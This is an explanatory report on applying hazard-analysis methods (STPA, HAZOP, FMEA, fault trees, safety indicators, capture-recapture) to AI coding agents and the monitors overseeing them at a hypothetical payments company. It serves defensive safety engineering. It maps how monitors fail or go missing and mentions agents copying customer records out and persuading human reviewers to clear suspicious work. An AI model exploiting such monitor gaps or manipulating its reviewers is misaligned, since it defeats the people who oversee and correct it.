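On most machines, a standard launcher attaches the monitor for the engineer. On experimental machines the engineer has to do it.

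Drawing up this table already reveals two gaps. The agent decides when to start a build but has no reading of the server's load. Nobody gets feedback on whether a session has a monitor, because the monitor reports only on sessions it is attached to.

Leveson and Thomas find missing feedback by working backwards from responsibilities. If the engineer is responsible for attaching the monitor, they have to know whether it is attached, so they need confirmation from the monitor. For the company as a whole, someone has to compare a list of running agents, taken from the machines, with the monitor's list. None of the four controllers has that job, so the company has to assign it.

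Carlucci and colleagues used a related method to look for such gaps in the published frameworks of AI developers. Four control actions had no named person or body to carry them out, including the authority to pause, restrict or reroute a deployment. The frameworks named an authority that could expand a deployment but none that could shrink it. The companies may have assigned these roles without disclosing them. At the payments company, any engineer can start more agents, but nobody is responsible for reducing their number when the build server fills up.

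A control structure shows who can give a command but not whether the command takes effect. For example, the responder can tell a session to stop, but the command may not arrive, or a build that the agent started may keep running after the session stops. Analysts look for these cases in the later steps.

### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analysts consider four ways each control action could lead to a hazard: the controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it too long or stop it too soon.

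| Control action | Not given | Given wrongly | Badly timed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer attaches the monitor | A session on an experimental machine has no monitor | The monitor runs with another project's alert rules | The monitor starts after the agent has begun work | The monitor stops while the agent's background job is still running |
| Agent starts a build | The agent submits a fix without testing it | The agent starts a full build when the server is nearly full | The agent tests the code before its last change is saved | A build keeps running after the task is over |
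| Monitor pauses the agent | The agent goes on copying customer records | The pause leaves a build holding the server, and other teams wait | The pause comes after the records have left | The pause ends before anyone has reviewed the alert |
| Responder stops the session | An agent goes on overloading the server | The responder stops an agent that is repairing a payments failure | The server has already failed | Not applicable, because stopping is a single command |

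The cells under "Given wrongly" include harm caused by the safeguards themselves, which a list of threats from the agent would omit. Mylius' analysis of a different AI agent has similar entries, such as a team shutting down a deployment although no data has been stolen, or a request for human review staying open so long that it creates a bottleneck.

Each entry needs to state the context in which the action is hazardous. Starting a full build, for example, is normally harmless and becomes a hazard only when the server is nearly full. Leveson and Thomas call the four forms "provably complete", which is plausible because an action is either absent or present, and one that is present can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its length. But this claim covers only the forms, so analysts still have to identify contexts such as the nearly full server.

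A formal procedure can make the search for contexts more thorough. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, separates states where providing an action is hazardous from states where withholding it is. Suppose three yes-or-no conditions matter to a build: whether the server is nearly full, whether an urgent fix is waiting, and whether the agent has a monitor. Analysts then have eight combinations to check. Ten conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, which a program could list but people would struggle to judge one by one. The combinations also cover only the conditions that analysts thought to list.

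The analysts keep an unsafe action in the table even if a safeguard should prevent the harm. If they deleted "the agent goes on copying customer records" because the network blocks such transfers, they would never consider what happens when the block fails.

An entry that matches no hazard often means the hazard list is incomplete. Suppose the agent temporarily switches off a billing test, and the responder stops the session before the agent turns it back on. The test stays off, and the next faulty fix reaches shoppers unnoticed. None of the four hazards describes this, so the company adds a fifth, "live payments code changes while its tests are off".

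### Loss scenarios

The last step is to explain why each unsafe action might occur. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The sensors reported a touchdown, and the computer switched off the thrusters while the craft was still in the air. The computer followed its rules, but its process model was wrong because the feedback was misleading.

A similar scenario shows how an agent could end up running without a monitor even though nobody breaks a rule and no equipment fails. An engineer moves a long task to an experimental machine and assumes that every session there gets a monitor automatically, as it does on ordinary machines. The company's dashboard seems to confirm this, because it reports that 100% of sessions have a monitor. But it counts only the sessions visible to the monitor, so the new one is missing from both the numerator and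 the denominator.

The server overload has a different explanation. When the agent requests a build, the server replies only that it has accepted the request, so the agent treats the server as having enough capacity. The monitor reads the same reply and finds nothing to flag. When the server slows down, the infrastructure team gets an alert about the queue, and the responder may get one about the agent. Each assumes the other is handling the problem.

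Analysts also look for cases in which a controller gives the right command but nothing carries it out. For example, the engineer might attach the monitor correctly, but if its credential for the trace store has expired, the monitor runs without reading anything. A count of attached monitors would still include this session. The analysis therefore leads to two requirements. The launcher must be installed on every machine, and it must not start an agent until the monitor has detected a harmless test event in that session's trace.

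Newcomers to STPA often get stuck on building scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check the set for gaps. STPA still depends on judgement throughout. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and list different hazards, and they present their own results as "one defensible application".

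### HAZOP for the link to the build server

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is an older method from the chemical industry. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes it as a structured examination of a process to find problems that could endanger people or equipment or prevent efficient operation. A team states what one part of the process should do, then combines that intention with a fixed set of guide words to generate possible deviations from it.

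At the payments company, the intention might be that the agent sends one build request for its current code and the server returns the test results within ten minutes.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | No result comes back | The agent assumes that the tests passed |
| More | The agent sends 400 requests | Other teams' builds wait for hours |
| Less | The server runs only half the tests | A faulty fix looks sound |
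| As well as | The results include customer records from a test database | Everyone who can open the build log can read them |
| Reverse | The server starts the agent, because a failed build triggers an automatic repair | The agent works in a session that no engineer launched |
| Other than | The agent receives the results of another team's build | The agent changes code that was correct |
| Late | The result arrives after 20 minutes | The agent has already sent the request again |

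The method is good at finding problems in flows, such as too many requests or missing results. "Reverse" is particularly useful here because few people would think of a build server as something that launches agents, and a session that begins this way might bypass the launcher and its monitor.

HAZOP is weaker at finding hazards that come from the design's intention. Suppose the design tells every agent to retry a failed build at once. If one bad package makes 300 builds fail, 300 agents will resubmit them together and may overload the server, even though nothing has deviated from the design. The team would notice this only if it questioned the retry rule. Carlucci and colleagues decided against using HAZOP in their analysis because it assumes well-defined process steps with clear intentions. A build request fits that assumption, but a task like "fix the billing bug" leaves the agent to choose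 its own steps.

### Failure mode and effects analysis for the monitor

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts first list the components of a system, then list the ways each could fail and identify the causes and effects of each failure. A common extension, FMECA, also ranks the failures by severity and probability. Thomas traces the approach to a 1949 procedure for weapons systems.

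*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI and includes the signals that would reveal each failure. Its failures range from tool time-outs and interface changes to organisational problems such as unclear escalation paths. Part of such an analysis for the payments company's monitor might look like this:

| Component | Failure | Cause | Effect | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
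| Trace collector | Sends no records | Expired credential | The monitor reads nothing and raises no alerts | Records per session fall to zero |
| Reviewing model | Gives no verdict | Too many sessions at once | The agent waits, or carries on unchecked if the system fails open | Response times rise |
| Reviewing model | Misreads tool calls | An update changes the trace format | The monitor misses events it used to catch | Planted test events go unflagged |
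| Alert sender | Pages the wrong person | Outdated staff list | Nobody stops the session | Alerts stay unacknowledged |

FMEA suits equipment like this, whose parts people know well and can list. It would have revealed the expired credential faster than STPA, and it would not have needed a model of the whole company.

But FMEA would probably miss the session that never had a monitor, because no monitor components are running on the experimental machine, so none can fail. The analysts might find the problem if they listed the launcher as a component with the failure "does not attach the monitor", but not if they considered only machines that have a launcher. Similarly, Mirto and colleagues point out that agents' failures often arise from how the planner, memory, tools and users interact, so evidence about each component isn't enough.

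Thomas identifies two further weaknesses. FMEA considers one failure at a time, so it can miss harm caused by several failures together. For example, a reviewing model that gives no verdict does little damage if the harness holds the agent's action, and a fail-open setting does no damage while the model responds, but together they let the agent work unchecked. Analysts using FMEA also spend time on failures that endanger nobody, such as a broken chart on the monitor's dashboard.

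### A fault tree for an unstopped data transfer

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1961 to find combinations of failures that could launch a Minuteman missile by accident. Analysts choose one unwanted event and work down through its causes, joining them with AND if all must occur and with OR if any one is enough.

Suppose the unwanted event is that an agent sends customer records outside the company and nobody stops the transfer. Its tree can be written on one line:

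unstopped transfer = attempt AND open route AND (no monitor OR missed by monitor OR late response)

A minimal cut set is a combination of causes that is sufficient for the event and includes no unnecessary cause. This tree has three, each consisting of an attempt, an open network route and one of the three causes in brackets. Since all three require an open route, closing the network to such transfers would prevent the event regardless of how the monitor performs.

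With probabilities, the tree also gives an estimate. Suppose agents attempt two such transfers a year, by mistake or otherwise, and the network lets 10% through. The monitor is missing from 5% of sessions and misses 10% of the transfers in the others, and the responder is too late for 20% of its alerts. If these causes are independent, the expected number of unstopped transfers a year is

2 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.06

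or about one every 16 years. But the sessions without a monitor run on experimental machines, which may have no network block either. If all of them lack it, and the network still lets through 10% of attempts overall, the rate doubles to about one every eight years. None of the individual probabilities has changed. Thomas gives the space shuttle Challenger as an example of the same mistake: engineers had treated two seals as independent, but cold and mechanical pressure made both fail.

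Analysts have to choose the event at the top of a fault tree before they build it, and the method doesn't help them choose. The overloaded build server isn't in this tree, and wouldn't be in any tree until someone chose it as the top event. The method also gives little help in finding causes. Thomas noticed that one published tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system left out the possibility that an alert appears and the air traffic controller doesn't see it.

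There is also no rule for when to stop breaking events down into their causes. The payments company could leave "late response" as a single box with a probability of 20%. But if responders are slow because most alerts are false, stopping there would miss the cause, and making the monitor more sensitive would probably slow them further.

### Past incidents and dependency maps

Lists of past failures can supply causes that analysts wouldn't think of. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) collected 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes from 40 widely used software projects for agents. The researchers studied 385 faults by hand and sorted them by type, symptom and root cause. They found that failures rarely stayed within one component.

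The company could go through such a list and ask whether each root cause exists in its own system. Analysts can use published incidents the same way if they generalise them. OpenAI's July breach suggests asking which services inside a sandbox also connect to the internet. The telemetry outage suggests asking whether the load from the monitor grows faster than the number of agents. The Medicare case suggests deciding in advance whom to contact at an outside organisation.

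Lists of past failures are quick to use and hard to dismiss, since every entry has already happened to someone. But they contain only failures that people noticed. Closed issues and merged changes mostly record problems that a programmer could fix in the code, so they are likely to under-represent failures caused by unclear responsibilities or a supplier's outage.

A dependency map shows routes to harm that may not have caused an incident yet. To build one, analysts list every service, credential and supplier that each part of the system needs, then what each of those needs. They then reverse the list to show everything that relies on each dependency.

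| Dependency | Agent | Build server | Monitor | Responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Writes code with its model | | Reviews traces with its model | |
| Release credential | Can use it indirectly, by starting a build | Holds it | | |
| Staff login service | | | | Needs it to stop a session |
| Messaging service | | | Sends alerts through it | Receives alerts through it |
| Public package site | | Downloads software from it | | |

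A row with several entries may reveal a common cause of failure, as the model supplier's row does for the agent and its monitor.

The credential row shows a route that a list of the agent's own permissions would omit. The agent's credential gives access only to the code store, but the agent can start a build, and the build server can release code to the live payments system. Unless the server checks for an engineer's approval, the agent could change that system without holding the release credential.

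Another hazard in the login row is that if the login service fails, the responder can't log in to stop a session, but agents already running continue. OpenAI's engineers faced a similar problem in December 2024, when the fault they had to repair also blocked their access.

A dependency map goes out of date whenever a team adds a service, and its completeness depends on what suppliers disclose. The company can check its own part of the map by looking in network logs for connections that the map omits. The map shows the routes harm could take but not how likely each one is, so analysts need another method to decide which routes matter.

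### A decision for every hazard

For each hazard, the company must then decide whether to attach a monitor that would detect it, build a barrier that prevents it, or declare a gap. Some hazards need both a monitor and a barrier.

| Hazard | Decision | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| An agent works with no monitor attached | Barrier: no agent starts until its monitor has detected a test event. Monitor: an hourly comparison of running agents with monitored sessions | Platform team |
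| The build server has no room for urgent work | Barrier: agents can use at most half the server. Monitor: a load alert that goes to both the infrastructure team and the responder | Infrastructure team |
| Unapproved code runs in the live payments system | Barrier: the server releases only code that an engineer has approved | Payments team |
| People with no need for customer data can read it | Monitor: a daily scan of build logs and shared folders | Security team |
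| Live payments code changes while its tests are off | Barrier: the server refuses to release code if a test is off | Payments team |
| Nobody can stop an agent during a login failure | Barrier: emergency access that doesn't use the login service | Platform team |
| A supplier's fault weakens the agent and the monitor together | Declared gap: a second supplier would have to receive confidential traces. Reopen after any fault that affects both | Head of engineering |
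| An agent disrupts an outside organisation's service | Declared gap: the company can't measure the effect on the other side. Reopen after any complaint, or if agents gain wider internet access | Security team |

Only the scan for customer data resembles the monitoring in a typical safety case about theft, and even that scan looks for misplaced data rather than a thief. The barrier for the build server would help even if every agent behaved well.

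Filling in the table can also reveal decisions that depend on one another. The rule against releasing code while a test is off makes payments safer, but it would delay an urgent repair if an agent had left a test off. The analysts should therefore treat each new barrier as part of the system and check its control actions against the same four forms. For this barrier, "given wrongly" would mean refusing to release the repair.

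An empty cell would be worse than one marked as a gap, because a reader couldn't tell whether the company had accepted the risk or forgotten it.

### Safety performance indicators

The table depends on assumptions that may stop being true, for example that every machine has the launcher. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires developers to use safety performance indicators to test such assumptions during operation.

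*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity, a threshold and a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument. A number that supports no claim is just a performance measure. How smoothly a car corners matters to passengers, for example, but it is a safety indicator only if the safety case relies on it.

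| Claim in the safety case | The claim fails if |
|---|---|
| Every working agent has a monitor | The hourly comparison finds any agent without one |
| The agent can't reach the live billing database | Anyone logs in there with the agent's credential |
| Responders stop serious cases in time | More than 5% of planted alerts go unanswered for ten minutes |
| Agents overload the build server no more than once a year on average | The server has four or more such overloads in a year |

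An indicator tests the argument against the combined record of all the agents, whereas a runtime monitor checks the behaviour of one agent. A monitor might pause a session during an overload, but a single overload doesn't refute a claim that allows one a year, just as one crash doesn't refute a claim that allows one in 100 million kilometres.

With the threshold of four overloads in a year, the company could rely on a false claim for a long time. If the true average is one overload a year and overloads are independent, four or more would occur in only about 2% of years, so false alarms would be rare. But if the true average is three a year, the count would reach four in only about 35% of years.

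Lagging indicators count harm after it happens. Leading indicators, such as unanswered test alerts or an agent without a monitor, can reveal a problem before it causes harm. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL 4600 doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. A leading indicator is useful only if it predicts harm. RIVM, a Dutch public institute, recommends that indicators have a causal link with the risk and suggests attaching a concrete action to each one.

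When an indicator crosses its threshold, the operator of a fleet of cars might lower their speed, keep them out of certain areas or take them off the road. The payments company could reduce the number of agents, withdraw a tool or stop all sessions on experimental machines. It should agree on these responses in advance, because a loss could occur while people are still deciding what to do.

An indicator can stay within its threshold even when the claim it monitors is false. If the agent reached the billing database through the build server's credential, a count of logins with the agent's own credential would stay at zero. Large safety cases also contain more claims than anyone can measure. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose indicators that monitor the other indicators. One detects losses that occur although no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold. If the build server failed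 while every leading indicator looked normal, the company would know that an indicator was missing or badly chosen, and could return to the control structure to look for the feedback it lacked.

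## How complete hazard inventories are

Analysts can follow every step of a method such as STPA and still not know how many hazards they have missed. Suppose a company has listed 80 hazards and a new method adds ten. The list has gone from 80% to 90% complete if 100 hazards exist, but only from 8% to 9% if 1,000 exist. Researchers testing a method can count the hazards it adds, but they rarely know the total.

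### STPA on frontier AI

Mylius worked alone and took the scenario from a safety case that Korbak and colleagues sketched in 2025. In it, an AI company uses an agent to run research experiments on sensitive code, and the agent might send the code to outsiders. Mylius accepted a list of 18 hazards as given, examined one of them, and looked for the causes of four unsafe control actions.

Several of these causes had little to do with the agent's skill at stealing. Staff might detect a theft attempt but delay the shutdown because the company wants the research finished, and the security team might lack the authority to insist. The agent might persuade a human reviewer to clear suspicious work. A software bug might stop a command from taking effect, and nobody might check whether it had worked.

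These are plausible additions to the safety case, but Korbak and colleagues never meant their sketch to be exhaustive, so improving on it was fairly easy. No second analyst studied the same scenario without STPA, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The system was also hypothetical, so there were no real failures to compare with the results.

Carlucci and colleagues analysed a generic AI company's internal coding agent, which they reconstructed from public documents. They examined the surrounding organisation as well as the model, whereas most existing frameworks attribute loss of control to a misaligned model. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies by reviewing published safety frameworks. Using STPA, they identified eight hazards and about 250 scenarios that could lead to a loss. They also identified four patterns using FRAM (Functional Resonance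 Analysis Method), which looks for harm that builds up from ordinary variation in people's work.

In one hazard pattern, staff gradually grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while reviewers face more and more code. Each decision is reasonable, but the combined effect is to weaken every safeguard at once. In another, the agent's own code and tests gradually become the standard by which reviewers judge its later work. Both patterns can occur without a misaligned model or a broken component, so a list of threats posed by the model would probably omit them.

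The team discarded two further patterns, one because it was unrealistic under the assumed safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. It did not confirm that any of the remaining hazards or patterns occurs in practice, because only AI companies have the operational records needed to do so.

A trial at Google came closer to a test against real events. According to Mylius, two engineers spent five months of part-time work applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Measuring completeness would also require the number of major incidents that the analysis would not have prevented, because preventing four out of five would show much better coverage than preventing four out of 50.

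### Comparisons on trains, cars and aircraft

Older industries have compared hazard-analysis methods directly. In one comparison, STPA produced 19 safety requirements missing from the official analyses of an air traffic procedure. But *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) points out that earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA came from people who had helped develop STPA.

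Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) ran a fairer test in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis once, each on a different system: a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system or an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They rotated the pairings so that no technique always had the easiest system or the best group. For each task, the students had two hours of training and two hours to work, and each group then agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software.

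| Technique | Share of all findings | Share of requirement types | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

These are averages over the three systems. STPA took 23% longer than FMEA but produced 36% more findings, so the extra time probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Fault tree analysis starts from a single unwanted event, so its shorter lists are less surprising.

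Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated the first measure, which they call "recall", by dividing each technique's findings by the total from all three. The three averages add up to 100%, so either no two groups found the same requirement or the researchers counted duplicates separately. Either way, the calculation leaves out any requirement that every group missed, so it doesn't show what share of the necessary requirements a technique found. The experiment is reasonable evidence that STPA helps beginners write longer and more varied lists, but weak evidence about professionals. With only three lists per technique, one unusually good group could have changed the result.

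Sulaman and colleagues found a much smaller difference between STPA and FMEA. They analysed a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and then brakes automatically. One analyst had applied STPA in an earlier study. A second analyst, who hadn't reviewed those results, applied FMEA to the same documents and spent about as long. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. Both methods found 13 of the same hazards, so together they found 30 different ones.

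This study used only one analyst per method, so it can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industry experience, while the STPA analyst had about five years of research experience, which may have narrowed the gap between the methods. STPA described the causes in more detail, especially failures of communication between components.

For a company, how much the two methods' findings overlap matters more than which method did better. Either method alone would have missed more than a quarter of the hazards on the combined list. Neither found any hazard from human error. The researchers suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but it warns the driver and lets the driver take over braking, so a driver's mistake could plausibly matter.

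### HAZOP and later accidents

Accidents can provide the outside check that these comparisons lack. Investigators can see whether the hazard analysis a plant completed before an accident included what happened.

The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led many thousands of hazard and operability studies (HAZOPs), claims that when the conditions were right, the accidents that occurred can be found in the HAZOP report. These conditions include a competent leader, team members who know the plant, and up-to-date diagrams and procedures. The consultancy says that when a HAZOP missed a scenario, the usual reason was that the client had not agreed to analyse operations such as start-up.

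A firm that leads HAZOPs has an interest in this conclusion, and the conditions make the claim hard to refute. If an accident isn't in the report, someone can usually argue that the team lacked the right expert. A long report may also contain an entry as general as "too much flow", which would match many accidents. In a stricter check, assessors would compare the report with a mix of real and invented accidents, without knowing which were real. If they found the invented accidents in the report almost as often as the real ones, the matches would be weak evidence that the report was complete.

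The explanation for the misses is still useful because AI systems also fail during changes. Engineers' changes exposed or worsened two of Anthropic's three bugs in August 2025 and caused OpenAI's telemetry outage. A company that analyses only its agents' normal work would leave out operations comparable to a plant's start-up, such as switching to a new model or restoring a server after a failure.

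### Estimating what two teams both missed

A company can estimate how many hazards are missing without waiting for accidents, by comparing two independent lists. The technique is called capture-recapture, after the way ecologists count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one team at the payments company lists 40 hazards and another lists 30, with 20 in common. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all the hazards too, then its 40 are two thirds of the total, so about 60 exist:

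estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the teams listed 50 different hazards (40 + 30 − 20), which leaves about 10 unlisted. Even if all the assumptions hold, the number of unlisted hazards could be anywhere from none to about 20 because of chance alone.

The calculation assumes that a hazard found by one team is no easier for the other team to find than any other hazard. In practice, some hazards are much easier for everyone to find than others. Suppose there are 120 hazards, of which 40 are obvious and 80 are obscure.

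| | Number that exist | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious hazards | 40 | 32 | 24 | 19.2 |
| Obscure hazards | 80 | 8 | 6 | 0.6 |
| All hazards | 120 | 40 | 30 | 19.8 |

The last column gives the average overlap if the teams work independently within each group of hazards. The company would see the same 40, 30 and roughly 20 as before and again estimate about 60 hazards, which implies that 10 are unlisted. The actual number unlisted would be about 70. The estimate is too low because the teams tend to find the same obvious hazards, and under the formula, a large overlap implies that few hazards remain.

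A type of hazard that both teams overlook has no effect on the estimate. If neither team considers suppliers, the estimate will be 60 whether there are five supplier hazards or 500. When two teams have similar training and start from the same list of threats, the company should therefore read the result as "probably at least 10 more".

The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on software and the other on staff, their lists will overlap less than independent lists would. Matching the entries is another source of error, as the car study shows. With 22 and 21 hazards and 13 in common, the formula gives a total of about 36, six more than the 30 on the combined list. But two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each. If each of those pairs counts as one hazard, the lists have 22 and 19 entries with 11 in common, and the estimated total rises to 38,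 with eight unlisted. Neither total accounts for hazards from drivers' mistakes if neither method could find them.

A company can reduce shared blind spots by choosing teams with different backgrounds and methods and keeping their lists separate until both are finished. It should also be careful about having both teams use the same language model. Carlucci and colleagues used one to draft their 250 scenarios, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider. The company could also withhold a few past incidents from both teams and check how many appear on either list.

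### Estimating how often a new kind of incident will occur

A company with a record of incidents can also ask how likely the next one is to be of a new kind. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed the standard estimate, which grew out of wartime codebreaking:

chance that the next incident is new ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all incidents

Suppose the payments company has recorded 100 incidents, and 12 of them are each the only one of their kind. The next incident then has about a 12% chance of being unlike any before it. To see why, imagine removing each incident in turn and checking whether the other 99 include one like it. For 12 of the 100 they don't, so each of those 12 would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 99.

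If the company built a monitor to cover every kind of incident on its record, the Good-Turing estimate implies that about 12% of future incidents would still fall outside the monitor's classes at first. Good-Turing estimates this share, whereas capture-recapture estimates the number of missing hazards. The 12% could come from five unseen kinds or from 500 very rare ones, and the estimate doesn't measure how much damage they would do.

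The estimate depends on how the company sorts its incidents. If it merges "deleted a live table" and "overwrote a backup" into "damaged data", two unique incidents become two of the same kind, and the estimate falls even though the company has no new information. The company should set its categories before it counts. The record also includes only incidents that someone noticed, so kinds of harm that usually go unnoticed will make the true share of new kinds higher than the estimate.

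Related incidents also distort the estimate. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and counting that as 700 incidents would make little sense. Suppose 50 of the payments company's 100 records came from a single event, and no other record was of that kind. Counting the event once leaves 51 incidents, of which 13 are unique, and the estimate rises from 12% to about 25%.

The most demanding assumption is that future incidents will arise under the same conditions as past ones. A new model may use different tools, work for longer or attempt tasks that the old one never tried. Carlucci and colleagues describe one pattern in which a model upgrade changes the agent's behaviour overnight, while the monitor is still set up for the old model. Conditions can also change without an upgrade, for instance as staff grant agents more permissions.

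Splitting the record by model can reveal the problem. Suppose 80 of the 100 incidents involved older models and four of those were unique, while the other 20 involved the latest model and eight of those were unique. The rate is 5% for the older models and 40% for the latest one. If the company now uses only the latest model, 40% is the more relevant figure, even though it comes from just 20 incidents. For a model released tomorrow, the company would have no incidents to calculate a rate from, and the overall rate of 12% would be little more than a guess.

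### Do longer lists dilute attention?

These estimates may encourage a company to keep adding hazards, but staff who must deal with 200 minor hazards may have less time for the two that could destroy the company. Mylius discusses the related worry that a thorough process could make it harder to concentrate on the most significant risks. Carlucci and colleagues had a version of this problem when their 250 scenarios proved too detailed to work with, so they grouped them into about 30 types.

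The usual reply is that hazards must be listed before they can be ranked. A company that never listed an overloaded build server as a hazard can't have decided that it matters less than data theft. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left their results unranked, because only a developer with its own incident history and monitoring data could judge which hazards are likely or severe. They offer the list as candidates for such a developer to choose from.

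Mylius argues that if a company already knows which hazards concern it most, its safety work should concentrate on preventing those instead of aiming for full coverage. STPA links each unsafe action to the hazards and losses it could cause, so analysts can pursue only the actions that could lead to the worst losses. They still need to map the whole control structure first.

The reply works well as long as listing a scenario doesn't automatically create an alert for it. Reading and ranking 250 scenarios at half an hour each would take one person 125 hours, or about three weeks. If the company instead built an alert for every scenario and each alert raised two false alarms a week, staff would spend 125 hours every week checking 500 false alarms at 15 minutes each. The objection is therefore much stronger against monitoring every scenario than against listing them.

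Ranking can go wrong too. FMEA often multiplies scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. In the car study, each score ran from 1 to 5. An attacker impersonating one of the car's measuring devices scored 5 for severity but only 1 for likelihood and 3 for difficulty of detection. The product, 15, was the lowest of the 21 hazards, below the 18 for a failed warning display. Sulaman and colleagues say such products are misleading in some cases. STPA avoids the problem only because it has no ranking step.

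A company could rank hazards by severity first and use likelihood only to order those of similar severity, which would put the attacker in the top group. It should also keep the low-ranked hazards on the list and rescore them whenever it changes its model, since their likelihood scores will mostly reflect experience with the old model.
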